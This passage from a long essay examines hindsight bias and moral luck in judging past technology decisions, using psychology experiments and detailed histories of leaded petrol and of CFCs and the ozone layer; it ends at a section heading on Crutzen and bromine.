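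The researchers found the same effect when 40 students rated gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. A man who turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 was rated 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The ratings also depended on what would have happened if he had chosen differently. A man who took the certain $200 was rated 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, a government that declined a technology for good reasons may look foolish if another country's version succeeds.

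The first experiment had only twenty students, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people and found the effect again.

### The same flood precaution, before and after

Kamin and Rachlinski tested a judgement much closer to the ones people make about technologies, which is whether somebody should have paid for a precaution. Their 76 Stanford undergraduates listened to a recording of about half an hour, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge. An operator who watched the river through the winter could prevent floods by raising the bridge, at a cost of $100,000 a year. A flood would do $1 million of damage. Under a widely used legal rule, a defendant is negligent if

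B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. The city should therefore have hired the operator if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year.

Some students heard the evidence as members of a planning committee. The others heard it as jurors, after a flood had damaged a bakery, and the judge instructed them to consider only what the city could have known when it decided. Of the 25 committee members, 6 (24%) wanted to hire the operator, and the rest would have decided against it, as the city did. Of the 51 jurors, 29 (57%) held the city liable for negligence because it had not hired one.

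The difference does not show which group was right. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. If so, the committee was complacent, and knowing about the flood corrected the error. The students also judged alone, without a jury's discussion, and a trial may encourage people to look for someone to blame. But legal experience does not seem to remove the problem, since in later experiments, legal professionals who knew that a company had gone bankrupt judged its director more harshly and thought the bankruptcy easier to foresee.

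### Hindsight or moral luck?

People may judge more harshly after a disaster because they believe, as Nagel did, that results affect how much blame somebody deserves. Or they may believe that only the risk matters, but overestimate it because they know what happened.

Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), tried to tell these apart with a version of Nagel's bath example. A mother leaves her two-year-old beside a full bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. The child drowns in one version and is unharmed in the other. When 196 people each read one version, those who read about the death judged the mother more harshly. But when 95 others read both versions, 89% said the two mothers had acted equally wrongly and 87% said they were equally to blame.

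The researchers got similar results with a toymaker who buys paint from a company that has had problems with lead and does not have the paint tested. In one version three children die of lead poisoning, and in the other the paint is safe. Of 320 people who read both, 89% thought the two toymakers' acts equally wrong and 83% thought them equally to blame. 55% thought the toymakers deserved the same punishment, compared with 64% for the mothers.

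Another 566 people read one version of the bath story and estimated the chance of an accident. Those who had read about the drowning put it at 59% on average, and the others at 47%. The two groups agreed about what the mother had known and believed, but not about what she should have known, which is the question of negligence.

Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023), examined this mechanism in ten experiments with 2,043 people. In the first, a farmer houses her fruit pickers beside a river that flooded two years earlier and spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens. When the story ended with a flood killing a worker and two children, participants thought she had had better reason to expect a flood and was therefore more negligent. These changed estimates explained nearly all of the extra blame, but only about a third of the extra punishment.

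This supports the suggestion that people who blame the unlucky more are mostly misjudging risk. It weakens Nagel's case to the extent that the case relies on what people ordinarily think, although a survey cannot settle whether they are right. Outcomes do seem to matter directly when people decide on punishment. That need not conflict with the evidence view, because punishment can also deter others. Someone could think two makers of leaded toys were equally careless and still want to punish only the one whose toys killed children.

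Seeing both outcomes may not be enough if people do not compare them directly. The students in Baron and Hershey's experiments also read both, but at different points in a questionnaire, and nearly half the time they rated the decision higher when it succeeded.

### What reduces the bias

Researchers have tried several ways of helping people to ignore an outcome. Most have worked poorly.

| Method | What the researchers did | Result |
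|---|---|---|
| Warning | Kamin and Rachlinski's judge reminded some jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes | No effect: 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% of the other jurors |
| Effort or reward | Earlier researchers, cited by Kamin and Rachlinski, asked people to try harder or rewarded unbiased answers | No effect |
| Writing down reasons | Earlier researchers, cited by Kamin and Rachlinski, had people state why other outcomes could have happened | Reduced the bias |
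| Estimating first | Kneer and Skoczeń had people estimate the risk of a flood before they learned what happened | At most a small reduction |
| An expert's figure | Kneer and Skoczeń had an expert state how likely the harm had been before it happened | Worked best of the methods they tried |

An expert's figure works because it replaces the judge's own estimate. For a real technology, the nearest equivalent is a risk estimate written down at the time, ideally by someone with nothing to gain from the answer. Historians can also compare the harmful product side by side with one that turned out to be safe, though its makers had similar warnings. If the makers of the safe product do not seem careless, the historian should ask what else the makers of the harmful one did wrong.

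Some legal scholars have proposed splitting trials so that the jurors who decide on negligence do not learn about the accident. Kamin and Rachlinski doubt this is practical, since jurors would probably guess that an accident had happened. Hiding the outcome would be harder still for famous technologies, because almost anyone asked to judge leaded petrol already knows that lead is poisonous.

### When the outcome is fair evidence

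Baron and Hershey name two situations in which it is useful for a judge to consider the outcome. One is when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, as with a driver whose collision nobody filmed. The other is when similar decisions will come up again. Somebody who draws a red card from a deck of unknown make-up learns that it probably contains more red cards than they would otherwise have guessed, but drawing one from an ordinary shuffled deck teaches them nothing, because they already know that half the cards are red.

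Baron and Hershey used these two decks to test 111 students. In one version, another student bets on red from the unknown deck, loses, switches to the ordinary deck, and loses again. Twelve participants became less willing to let this student choose for them and three became more willing, although switching after the first loss was sensible.

A disaster can be strong evidence of how dangerous a technology was. Suppose a judge thinks it equally likely that a product had a 1% or a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If the disaster happens, the judge should be about 95% confident that the risk was 20%. But this does not show that the makers could have known beforehand that the risk was that high.

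Some hindsight bias may be a by-product of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) follows up an earlier study in which people estimated values for a set of objects and then learned the true values for some of them. Afterwards, the participants remembered their estimates as more accurate than they had been, but they also made better estimates for new objects of the same kind. A modern toxicologist reading a company's old reports could be in the same position, understanding the evidence better than its first readers did and finding it hard to imagine reading it without that knowledge.

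### From short stories to technologies

Most people in these experiments spent a few minutes on a story about one person's decision. Someone judging a real technology may have decades of records, but more records also give the judge more evidence to pick from. A company's files are likely to contain warnings about dangers that never appeared, and a judge who knows the outcome may skip them, just as Fischhoff's students gave weight to the facts that fitted the outcome they were told.

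The experiments are a reason to distrust a judge's impression that the harm was obvious, though they do not show that any particular verdict on a technology is wrong. They are not a reason to distrust a finding that a company received a certain report on a certain date. Most disputes fall between these two cases, because the report exists but people disagree about how alarming it should have seemed.

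The bias matters more when the decision was close. In the drawbridge case the threshold was 10%, so a judge who remembers a 5% risk as 15% reaches the wrong verdict. Suppose instead that a company could have prevented $10 million of harm by spending $10,000 on a test. The threshold is then 0.1%, so the company should have run the test whether the risk was 5% or 15%. The bias is therefore least likely to make a verdict of negligence wrong where the precaution was cheap and the possible harm was great.

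The inevitability view is open to the same bias, because it depends on estimating how likely someone else was to develop the technology. Fischhoff compares working back from a known outcome to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance might have got lost. A historian who knows that something was invented may similarly overlook the ways it might not have been.

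## Leaded fuel: was the harm foreseeable?

Hindsight bias is easier to guard against when judging leaded petrol than when judging most technologies, because many of the people involved wrote down what they expected before the harm appeared. Scientists described the dangers in letters in 1922, and some of the companies' replies survive.

### Warnings before the first sale

Midgley's laboratory at General Motors (GM) in Dayton, Ohio, found on 9 December 1921 that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped an engine knocking. Treating a gallon cost about a penny, according to *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005). During 1922 four scientists sent Midgley and Kettering warnings about the compound. One of them, Charles Kraus, had worked on it for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison". The companies' owners knew that it was dangerous to handle. *Applying Cost-Benefit Analysis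 to Past Decisions* (Ackerman, Heinzerling and Massey, 2004) quotes a letter of that year in which Pierre du Pont, the head of GM, described it as "very poisonous if absorbed through the skin".

Exhaust fumes were a separate danger because they would reach people who never touched the liquid. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, an assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the head of the laboratory that would have run them objected that they might take a year. He thought ordinary use would show whether there was a risk, and suggested relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked the chemical company DuPont about the danger, Midgley replied that he and his colleagues had considered it seriously, although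 "no actual experimental data has been taken".

Midgley was ill from lead himself that winter. Kovarik (1993), in *The Ethyl Controversy*, found letters in which he turned down speaking invitations because the work had affected his lungs. In another letter, he assured an oil engineer that exhaust did not contain enough lead to worry about. His main evidence was that a month's dust from a garage where engineers tested engines on the fuel held too little lead to poison a person. In March 1923 he told Kettering that they could capture a fifth of the American petrol market at three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

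### Deaths in the factories

Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923. At first, filling stations mixed the concentrated fluid into the petrol themselves, and one man in West Virginia later wrote that his arms had often been in it up to the elbows before anyone told him it was dangerous.

The first worker died in September 1923 at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey. Two more died at Dayton in April 1924, and Kettering soon afterwards pressed DuPont to double and then triple production. GM's president was worried and set up a medical committee, which delivered a very cautious report in August. Irénée du Pont, who ran the chemical company, wrote that the report's severity did not disturb him. He reasoned that nitroglycerin was more hazardous to make, and that exhaust would spread far less lead than worn paint did.

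In October 1924, five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil of New Jersey's new plant at Bayway died within days, and 35 suffered tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. DuPont engineers had visited a month earlier and found the precautions "grossly inadequate". Historians count between 15 and 19 deaths at the three sites by 1925.

The US Bureau of Mines had meanwhile been exposing animals to exhaust from leaded petrol. GM paid for the work, under a contract that let the manufacturers veto publication. On 31 October the Bureau reported that the danger of lead building up in the streets was "seemingly remote". Critics pointed out that the researchers had ventilated the animals' chamber well, so lead dust could not build up as it would in a garage. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the fuel anyway. The Ethyl Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil had set up to sell it,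 suspended sales on 5 May 1925. By then motorists had bought about 300 million gallons.

### The conference of May 1925

The Surgeon General called industry, labour and public health experts to Washington on 20 May. Kettering told them that alcohols and some other fuels could also prevent knock, but that the industry could not get the same result from the ordinary petrol that made up most of the supply. Frank Howard of Standard Oil and Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that might let a car go 50% further on a gallon of petrol. He said it would be a blunder to abandon it because of fears, and that only proven facts should stop it.

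Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had studied exhaust gases, calculated how much lead people would breathe in on New York's streets. He knew roughly how much carbon monoxide the street air contained, and how much lead an engine would emit for each litre of that gas. From this he estimated that someone breathing 4,000 to 5,000 litres of street air in ten hours would take in about half a milligram of lead. The accepted estimate was that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning.

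Henderson's figure was too high. In 1961 a federal survey of three cities found between 1.4 and 25 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. At the highest reading, his pedestrian would have inhaled about a tenth of a milligram. But he was right to worry, because later researchers found harm at doses much smaller than anyone at the conference thought dangerous.

Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, argued that lead is a slow poison whose symptoms people easily miss. A factory might control it, she said, "but how are you going to control the whole country?" She also cited a precedent from the First World War, when Britain found a substitute for a fighter-plane varnish that had poisoned about 92 workers and killed 12, even though it desperately needed aircraft. The United States had lost as many people to tetraethyl lead without a wartime emergency.

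Most of the public health officials did not want a permanent ban. Henry Vaughan, Detroit's health commissioner, reported that his staff had interviewed 170 men who handled the fuel or the concentrated fluid, and that none had an illness traceable to it. But David Edsall of Harvard had already told the conference that reports that nobody had fallen ill were worthless, since most people who absorb lead have only vague complaints. He thought the evidence showed a hazard but not how large it was, and that only long and careful study could determine its size.

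Some public defenders of the fuel had private doubts. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, admitted in a letter that he could agree with a colleague who said lead had no business in the human body, but he feared that human progress could not continue under such restrictions. So he knew about the risk and thought it worth taking.

### The report of January 1926

The conference asked for a committee of seven experts to report by the new year. Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided the states regulated it properly. Their evidence came from 252 men in Ohio, whom doctors checked for symptoms of poisoning, lead in their stools and "stippling" (dark specks in red blood cells that can be an early sign of lead). The figures below come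 from a draft that Kovarik found in a committee member's papers.

| Group | Men | Stippled blood cells | High lead in stools | Symptoms of poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, ordinary petrol | 36 | 12% | 6% | 0 |
| Drivers, leaded petrol | 77 | 12% | 2% | 0 |
| Garage workers, ordinary petrol | 21 | 24% | 6% | 0 |
| Garage workers, leaded petrol | 57 | 46% | 14% | 0 |
| Workers exposed to lead dust in factories | 61 | 93% | 81% | 23% |

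Drivers who used leaded petrol looked no worse than other drivers. Garage workers did look worse, but with only 21 men in the comparison group, a gap in stippling that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The absence of symptoms is also weak evidence of safety, because if leaded petrol had been poisoning one user in a hundred, a study of 134 users would still have had about a one in four chance of finding nobody ill. The researchers examined no children.

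The committee understood some of these limits. Edsall, a member, told his colleagues that without more work they would be presenting "a half-baked report". In the published version, the committee warned that wider use might be more hazardous, and that even slight storage of lead might eventually lead to "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It said the investigation must not lapse and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it.

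The government never carried out that request. Ethyl resumed sales in 1926 and took over the research. Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physiologist paid by the company, wrote in 1928 that there was no need to repeat such extensive studies at public expense, since the industry could pay for them. His own study found no evidence of a hazard. Another committee member, C.-E. A. Winslow of Yale, had wanted the report to recommend continuing to search for less poisonous additives, but his colleagues voted this down.

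### Kehoe's rule

Kehoe had told the 1925 conference that the company would stop distributing leaded petrol at once if anyone showed an actual hazard, but that it would not give up so useful a product because of opinions. Under this principle, which later writers named after him, a product stays on sale until its critics prove that it does harm. Joseph Aub of Harvard had instead asked the makers to prove first that leaded petrol was "not poisonous", because 15 billion gallons of it would scatter 50,000 tons of lead across the country every year.

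The rule works only if somebody independent is looking for the harm. Kehoe and his laboratory did nearly all the research on lead for the next four decades, while he was also Ethyl's medical director. Henderson had warned that not one ordinary doctor in a thousand would recognise mild poisoning from inhaled lead, so cases were unlikely to be noticed unless someone looked for them. And once nearly everybody breathed the exhaust, researchers had few unexposed people left to compare with the exposed.

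That last problem arose at the conference. Kehoe had collected samples from men in Columbus, Ohio, where he said nobody had sold leaded petrol, and found lead in those too. Edsall thought the samples must be faulty, because careful work elsewhere showed that lead was rare in healthy people. Kehoe came to argue that some lead in the body is natural, that people excrete it, and that it does no harm below a threshold. He put the threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children.

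In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that Kehoe had the wrong baseline. Patterson had been measuring lead in meteorites to date the Earth, and found contamination everywhere, even in his own hair. He concluded that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead, so "normal" people had already been exposed to lead from industry. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman collected teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren and found that those with more lead did worse at school, after allowing for family background.

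Removal began soon afterwards, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that cleaned the exhaust of new American cars from 1975. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced limits on lead in fuel in 1973. Ethyl sued, and a panel of judges set the limits aside, but the full appeals court restored them in 1976. It held that the agency did not need proof of actual harm, in effect rejecting Kehoe's rule.

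### Could engines have done without lead?

In April 1925 Midgley told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was the only material known to science that could reduce engine knock. Kovarik shows that he knew otherwise. A 1922 paper by Midgley had described alcohol and benzene as ways to reduce knock. In 1923 he advised navy airmen planning to cross the Pacific to use a blend of petrol, benzene and alcohol, because leaded fuel still fouled spark plugs and valves. Four months after the conference, Howard wrote privately to Kettering that benzene blends were as good as or better than Ethyl's petrol, and that they sold too well around Baltimore and Washington for Standard Oil to replace them.

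It is harder to show that these fuels could have supplied the whole country. Kovarik, who wrote two books on plant-based fuels before his research on lead, makes the best case for alcohol. The historian Stuart Leslie thinks Kettering and Midgley gave it up because it was expensive and scarce. Prohibition complicated alcohol production, and an oil industry body later said that a trial blend in Baltimore ran badly when water got into it. The Ford Motor Company recommended a German synthetic alcohol to the committee in 1925, but the Germans were making only 60,000 gallons a month. A 10% blend in the 15 billion gallons a year that Kettering expected Americans to burn would have needed about 2,000 times as much. Benzene is also poisonous, as Howard reminded the conference.

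Better refining was the most promising alternative to lead. Howard himself later agreed with one of Midgley's assistants that refining had done more than lead to improve petrol. The usual dose of lead raised the octane rating, which measures resistance to knock, by about 9 points, and a later refining process raised it by about 20. Without lead, the industry would probably have combined benzene, alcohol and better refining, petrol would have cost somewhat more, and engines would have improved more slowly for some years.

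The benefits of lead look smaller when compared with that alternative. Kovarik puts the usual gain in fuel economy at about 30%, and only in high-compression engines that were not yet on sale. The expected oil shortage that made this saving seem urgent did not happen, because prospectors found large new fields in the late 1920s.

Aviation is the strongest case for leaded fuel. In the Second World War, leaded high-octane fuel gave fighter aircraft more power, and British, American and German pilots all depended on it. Both sides therefore benefited, though defenders can fairly say that the Allies would have been worse off if only Germany had had it. That is a reason to make the additive for aircraft, which burned a small share of the world's fuel, but it does not show that family cars needed it.

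### Counting the harm

The fullest estimate for the United States is by McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*. They combined national surveys of blood lead, which began in 1976, with sales of leaded petrol to estimate levels for children born as far back as 1940. They then used earlier findings on how much IQ falls as blood lead rises to estimate that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 each. People born between 1951 and 1980 lost the most.

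The total is less certain than its precision suggests. Blood lead levels before 1976 are estimates, and blood tests do not show whether the lead came from exhaust, paint or water pipes. The link between lead and IQ comes from studies that had to separate the effects of lead from those of poverty and other disadvantages. But petrol's role is not in serious doubt. As American refiners removed lead from petrol, the average blood lead level in young children fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996, and other countries saw similar falls.

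Worldwide figures are rougher, because researchers have to apply measurements from a few well-studied countries to many others. Kovarik cites a 2010 United Nations assessment that put the toll at close to 1.1 million deaths and $2.4 trillion a year. The World Bank estimated in 1996 that countries would save more than ten times as much on health care as they spent switching to other fuels.

Most of the harm came long after the original decision. American petrol contained about 200,000 tons of lead a year at its peak in 1973, four times what Aub had feared. A government ban on leaded petrol in 1950 would have prevented most of the IQ loss that McFarland and colleagues estimated.

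### Would cost-benefit analysis have removed the lead?

A 1985 EPA study found that the benefits of removing the remaining lead from fuel far exceeded the costs, and economists often cite it to show that cost-benefit analysis can favour regulation. Ackerman and colleagues reply that the study came too late to deserve the credit. In the 1970s the EPA had already ordered refiners to remove about 80% of the lead, as a precaution and without any such analysis. A national health survey that happened to be under way recorded how quickly blood lead fell as they did so, and this supplied much of the evidence for the 1985 study. Ackerman and colleagues argue that if the EPA had waited in 1973 for proof that the benefits exceeded the costs, "we might still be waiting today".

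Alan Carlin, an EPA economist, disagrees in *The New Challenge to Cost-Benefit Analysis* (*Regulation*, 2005). He accepts that nobody can say what an analysis in 1973 would have concluded, but denies that it had to be unfavourable. Analysts could have used reasonable assumptions where they lacked measurements, or described some benefits without putting numbers on them. He adds that with today's evidence of harm, the 1973 decision would almost certainly pass a cost-benefit test, since the first and largest cut in a pollutant is normally cheaper per unit than the last. An agency can also still choose to be cautious, since the analysis is only advisory.

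The disagreement depends on how an analyst treats unknown benefits. Suppose, with invented figures, that removing the lead would cost 100 and that the benefit is equally likely to be 1,000 or nothing. An analyst who counts only proven benefits reports a loss of 100, while one who uses the odds counts the benefit as 500 and reports a gain of 400. Carlin is right that the method allows the second calculation. But in 1973 an agency would have had to defend those odds against an industry that demanded proof, and judges at first struck down even the rule that the EPA did make. Ackerman and colleagues are therefore persuasive about how officials would probably have used the method, but less so about the method itself.

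Carlin's point about today's evidence belongs to the results view because it relies on facts nobody had in 1973. It cannot show that an analysis at the time would have reached the right answer.

### When the decision became wrong

On the results view, selling leaded petrol for ordinary cars was a mistake from the start. The harm was very large, and other ways to reduce knock were feasible, even if they cost more. The verdict on leaded aviation fuel is less clear, because the alternative might have been weaker aircraft in a war.

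The evidence view gives different answers at different dates.

| Date | Decision | What the deciders had in front of them | Verdict on the evidence view |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1923 | To start selling | Written warnings about workers and street dust, and almost no data | Wrong |
| Mid-1924 | To expand production | Deaths at two plants and a very cautious medical report | Wrong, and the makers were plainly to blame |
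| January 1926 | To let sales resume | A small study with no poisoned drivers, and a request for more research | Defensible as a temporary measure |
| 1926 to 1965 | To carry on without independent research | The committee's warning, and far wider use than it had studied | Wrong |
| 1973 | To begin removing the lead | Patterson's findings, and reports of high lead levels in city dwellers | Right, but late |

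The first row needs a qualification. Nobody in 1923 foresaw that exhaust would lower the IQ of a generation, and a year of experiments on animals might not have revealed it. But the makers had received a specific warning about dust in the streets, and their untested product would reach millions of people. They owed the public a proper study before selling it, whatever that study would have found. The factory deaths are a simpler case, because the warnings described the danger that killed the workers.

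The decisions of 1926 to 1965 deserve the harshest judgement. The committee had said exactly what the government needed to find out, and the study would have cost little compared with the value of the market. Officials share the blame with the companies because they left the research to the people selling the fuel.

Howard and Kettering could not easily have argued that someone else would have sold leaded petrol anyway. Another chemist might well have found tetraethyl lead within a few years, since GM had been testing one element after another. But the rivals that Ethyl feared were mostly selling other remedies for knock, such as benzene blends and better-refined petrol. If GM had held back, those products would have taken more of the market, and a later seller of leaded petrol would have had to displace them.

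## CFCs: what if nobody could have foreseen the harm?

CFCs came from the same inventor and company as leaded petrol, but no scientist warned Midgley about them. They therefore test the evidence view. They also test the results view, because for decades they seemed to do only good.

### A refrigerant that was safe in a kitchen

Household refrigerators in the 1920s mostly ran on sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and larger refrigeration plants on ammonia. All three are toxic. Methyl chloride is also flammable, and it has so little smell that a family could breathe a leak without noticing. In 1929 doctors in Chicago reported 29 poisonings from refrigerators, ten of them fatal.

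General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, asked Midgley for a better refrigerant. Pitt notes that Midgley needed only three days to make the new gas, after spending years on tetraethyl lead. The gas was dichlorodifluoromethane, a carbon atom joined to two chlorine and two fluorine atoms. Midgley later recalled that the first guinea pig to breathe it was unharmed, but that a second batch killed the animal. The second batch was made with an impure ingredient, and four of the team's five bottles of that ingredient contained the impurity. He thought that if they had opened one of those four first, they would have dropped the idea.

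The US Bureau of Mines then exposed dogs, monkeys and guinea pigs for twelve weeks to air that was one-fifth refrigerant, and found no lasting harm. Midgley breathed in a lungful of the refrigerant at a chemists' meeting in 1930 and blew out a candle with it, to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable.

Testing CFCs on animals was a sensible way to check the danger of a leak in a kitchen, but it could not have revealed the danger to the ozone layer. Sydney Chapman published the first theory of how sunlight makes ozone in 1930, and it involved only oxygen. Chemists knew that chlorine could break down ozone in a flask, but they had no reason to think that gas from refrigerators would reach the ozone layer, and no instrument that could have detected it there.

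### How chlorine destroys ozone

An ozone molecule is three oxygen atoms joined together, and most of the world's ozone lies between about 15 and 35 kilometres up. CFCs do not dissolve in rain or react with much in the lower air, so over several years the winds carry them that high. The stability that made them safe in a kitchen is what allows them to get there. Then:

1. Strong ultraviolet light knocks a chlorine atom off the CFC: CCl₂F₂ + light → CClF₂ + Cl
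2. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
3. A loose oxygen atom frees the chlorine again: ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is now free to attack another ozone molecule. One atom can destroy about 100,000 of them before it drifts down and rain washes it out.

The process differs over Antarctica. For most of the year, the chlorine there is held in compounds that don't destroy ozone. In winter, a ring of winds keeps the air cold enough for thin clouds to form, and reactions on the cloud particles release the chlorine in a form that spring sunlight splits into atoms. There are few free oxygen atoms at that height, so ClO molecules react with each other instead, and sunlight then releases their chlorine. The hole therefore opens every spring, and a cold, steady winter makes it bigger.

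### From a detector to a treaty

In 1957 the British scientist James Lovelock invented a detector sensitive enough to find traces of CFCs in ordinary air. He took one on a voyage to Antarctica and back in 1971–72 and found CFCs all along the route. The atmosphere held roughly as much as industry had ever made. He wrote in 1973 that the gases posed no conceivable hazard. He later called this one of his greatest blunders and said he should have limited the claim to the amounts then in the air.

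Lovelock's measurements led Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, to ask what became of the gases. He and Mario Molina, who had just joined his laboratory, worked out the chlorine reactions within months. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, recalls sending their unpublished paper to the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, who invited him to lecture on it in Stockholm in April 1974. *Nature* published it that June. Rowland and Molina soon estimated that emissions at the then-current rate would eventually destroy 7–13% of the world's ozone.

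Manufacturers replied that this was only a theory. DuPont, the largest of them, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 that it would stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. Kehoe had made a similar promise about leaded petrol, but this time scientists outside the industry did much of the research. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and makers switched to pumps or to propane and butane, which were cheaper. The European Community, whose manufacturers wanted to protect their exports, asked only for a 30% cut in the use of CFCs in spray cans and a limit on production capacity that was above actual output.

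The scientific case against CFCs then appeared to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual ozone loss at about 7% in 1976, 16% in 1979, 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. None of these estimates included the reactions on polar clouds, which nobody had yet thought of. DuPont had been looking for substitutes but largely stopped in about 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely.

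In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. Crutzen (1997), in *The stratospheric ozone hole*, ranks this among the greatest surprises in the history of atmospheric science. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, before scientists had settled the cause of the hole. The treaty at first required only that CFC production be halved by the end of the century. In March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after a panel of scientists had reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments tightened the treaty in 1990 and again in 1992, when they agreed that rich countries would end production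 by 1996.

### Why the substitutes came quickly

Chemists already knew what kind of compound to look for. If a compound's molecules contain hydrogen, reactions in the lower atmosphere destroy most of it before it reaches the ozone layer. Such compounds cost more than CFCs, so no company wanted to sell them while CFCs remained legal. In 1986 DuPont estimated that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if rules created a market for them. Only a couple of dozen companies made CFCs, and the largest expected to sell the replacements too. Some users needed no new gas. Electronics firms, for example, found they could clean circuit boards with water-based liquids or leave them uncleaned.

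The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join and set up a fund to help poorer countries. The Ozone Secretariat reports that governments agreed in November 2026 to give the fund $695 million for 2027 to 2029. It also reports that they have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. CFCs are therefore a partial exception to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that a technology is easy to change only before anyone knows its effects.

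Replacing CFCs still caused problems. Pitt complains that many of the replacements caused equipment trouble, and that some refrigerators went back to flammable gases or ammonia. The most common substitutes, HFCs, do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

### Worlds without the treaty

Two teams have modelled what would have happened if nobody had restricted CFCs. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) used a NASA computer model in which the chemistry, winds and temperature of the atmosphere affect one another. It assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3% a year, about half the rate of the early 1970s. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The polar holes lasted all year. In the 2050s the air above the tropics became cold enough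 for the ozone-destroying reactions seen over Antarctica, and ozone in the lower part of the tropical ozone layer fell almost to nothing. By 2060 the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in northern summers.

Young, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, included the effect on plants. They also assumed 3% annual growth in CFCs, and they used the extra ultraviolet light from an atmospheric model as input to a model of how plants grow and store carbon. In their model, plants and soils held 325–690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of the century than in a world with the treaty. That would leave an extra 115–235 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air and warm the world by another 0.5–1.0°C. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting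 chance* puts the total extra warming at 2.5°C. The estimate for plants is less certain, since nobody has measured how a forest responds to so much ultraviolet light.

Both studies compare the real world with one in which nobody ever reacts. Growth of 3% a year from 1987 to 2065 would multiply production by ten, even as ozone loss visibly harmed people. Governments would surely have stepped in before then, and consumers might have acted even sooner. Young accepts this, saying in a Lancaster University press release quoted in Advanced Science News's *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming* that he hoped the world would never have reached the state he simulated. The models are better evidence of how dangerous the chemicals were than of how much the treaty achieved. But politicians were not bound to succeed. NASA Earth Observatory quotes Richard Stolarski, one of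 Newman's co-authors, as saying that he had not expected the treaty to work so well.

In 1996, a Dutch team led by Harry Slaper published a comparison that was more useful because it included partial restrictions. The team estimated skin cancer rates in the United States and north-western Europe under three sets of rules.

| Rules on production | Effect on skin cancer |
|---|---|
| No limits | Up to four times the rate by 2100 |
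| The treaty as signed in 1987 | Up to twice the rate by 2100 |
| The treaty as amended in 1992 | Almost 10% above the old rate at the peak, around 2060 |

The last row is closest to what governments did, and it shows that they did not avert all the harm. Skin cancer takes decades to develop, so people are still falling ill because of ozone that CFCs destroyed in the 1980s and 1990s.

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

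The UN's scientific panel has published the executive summary of its 2026 ozone assessment. The full report is due at the end of the year, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from NOAA, the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, which helps lead the work. In November 2026, NOAA and NASA said the ozone layer was still on track to recover later this century. According to WMO, the level of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica has fallen since 2000 about a third of the way back to what it was before the ozone hole appeared.

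Newman estimates that even the unusually large ozone hole of 2026, which averaged 25 million square kilometres, could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at the peak they reached in 2000.

The forecast date of recovery has also slipped. Newman once expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by 2032, as Live Science's *Climate Success Story* reports. Most recently, researchers have found that leakage from factories that still use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw material could delay recovery. Reimann and colleagues (2026) estimate that typically 3.6% of production leaks, whereas earlier forecasts assumed 0.5%. According to MIT, ozone at middle latitudes would return to its 1980 level by 2066 if leakage were 0.5%, but not until 2073 at the present rate.

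### Crutzen and the bromine world

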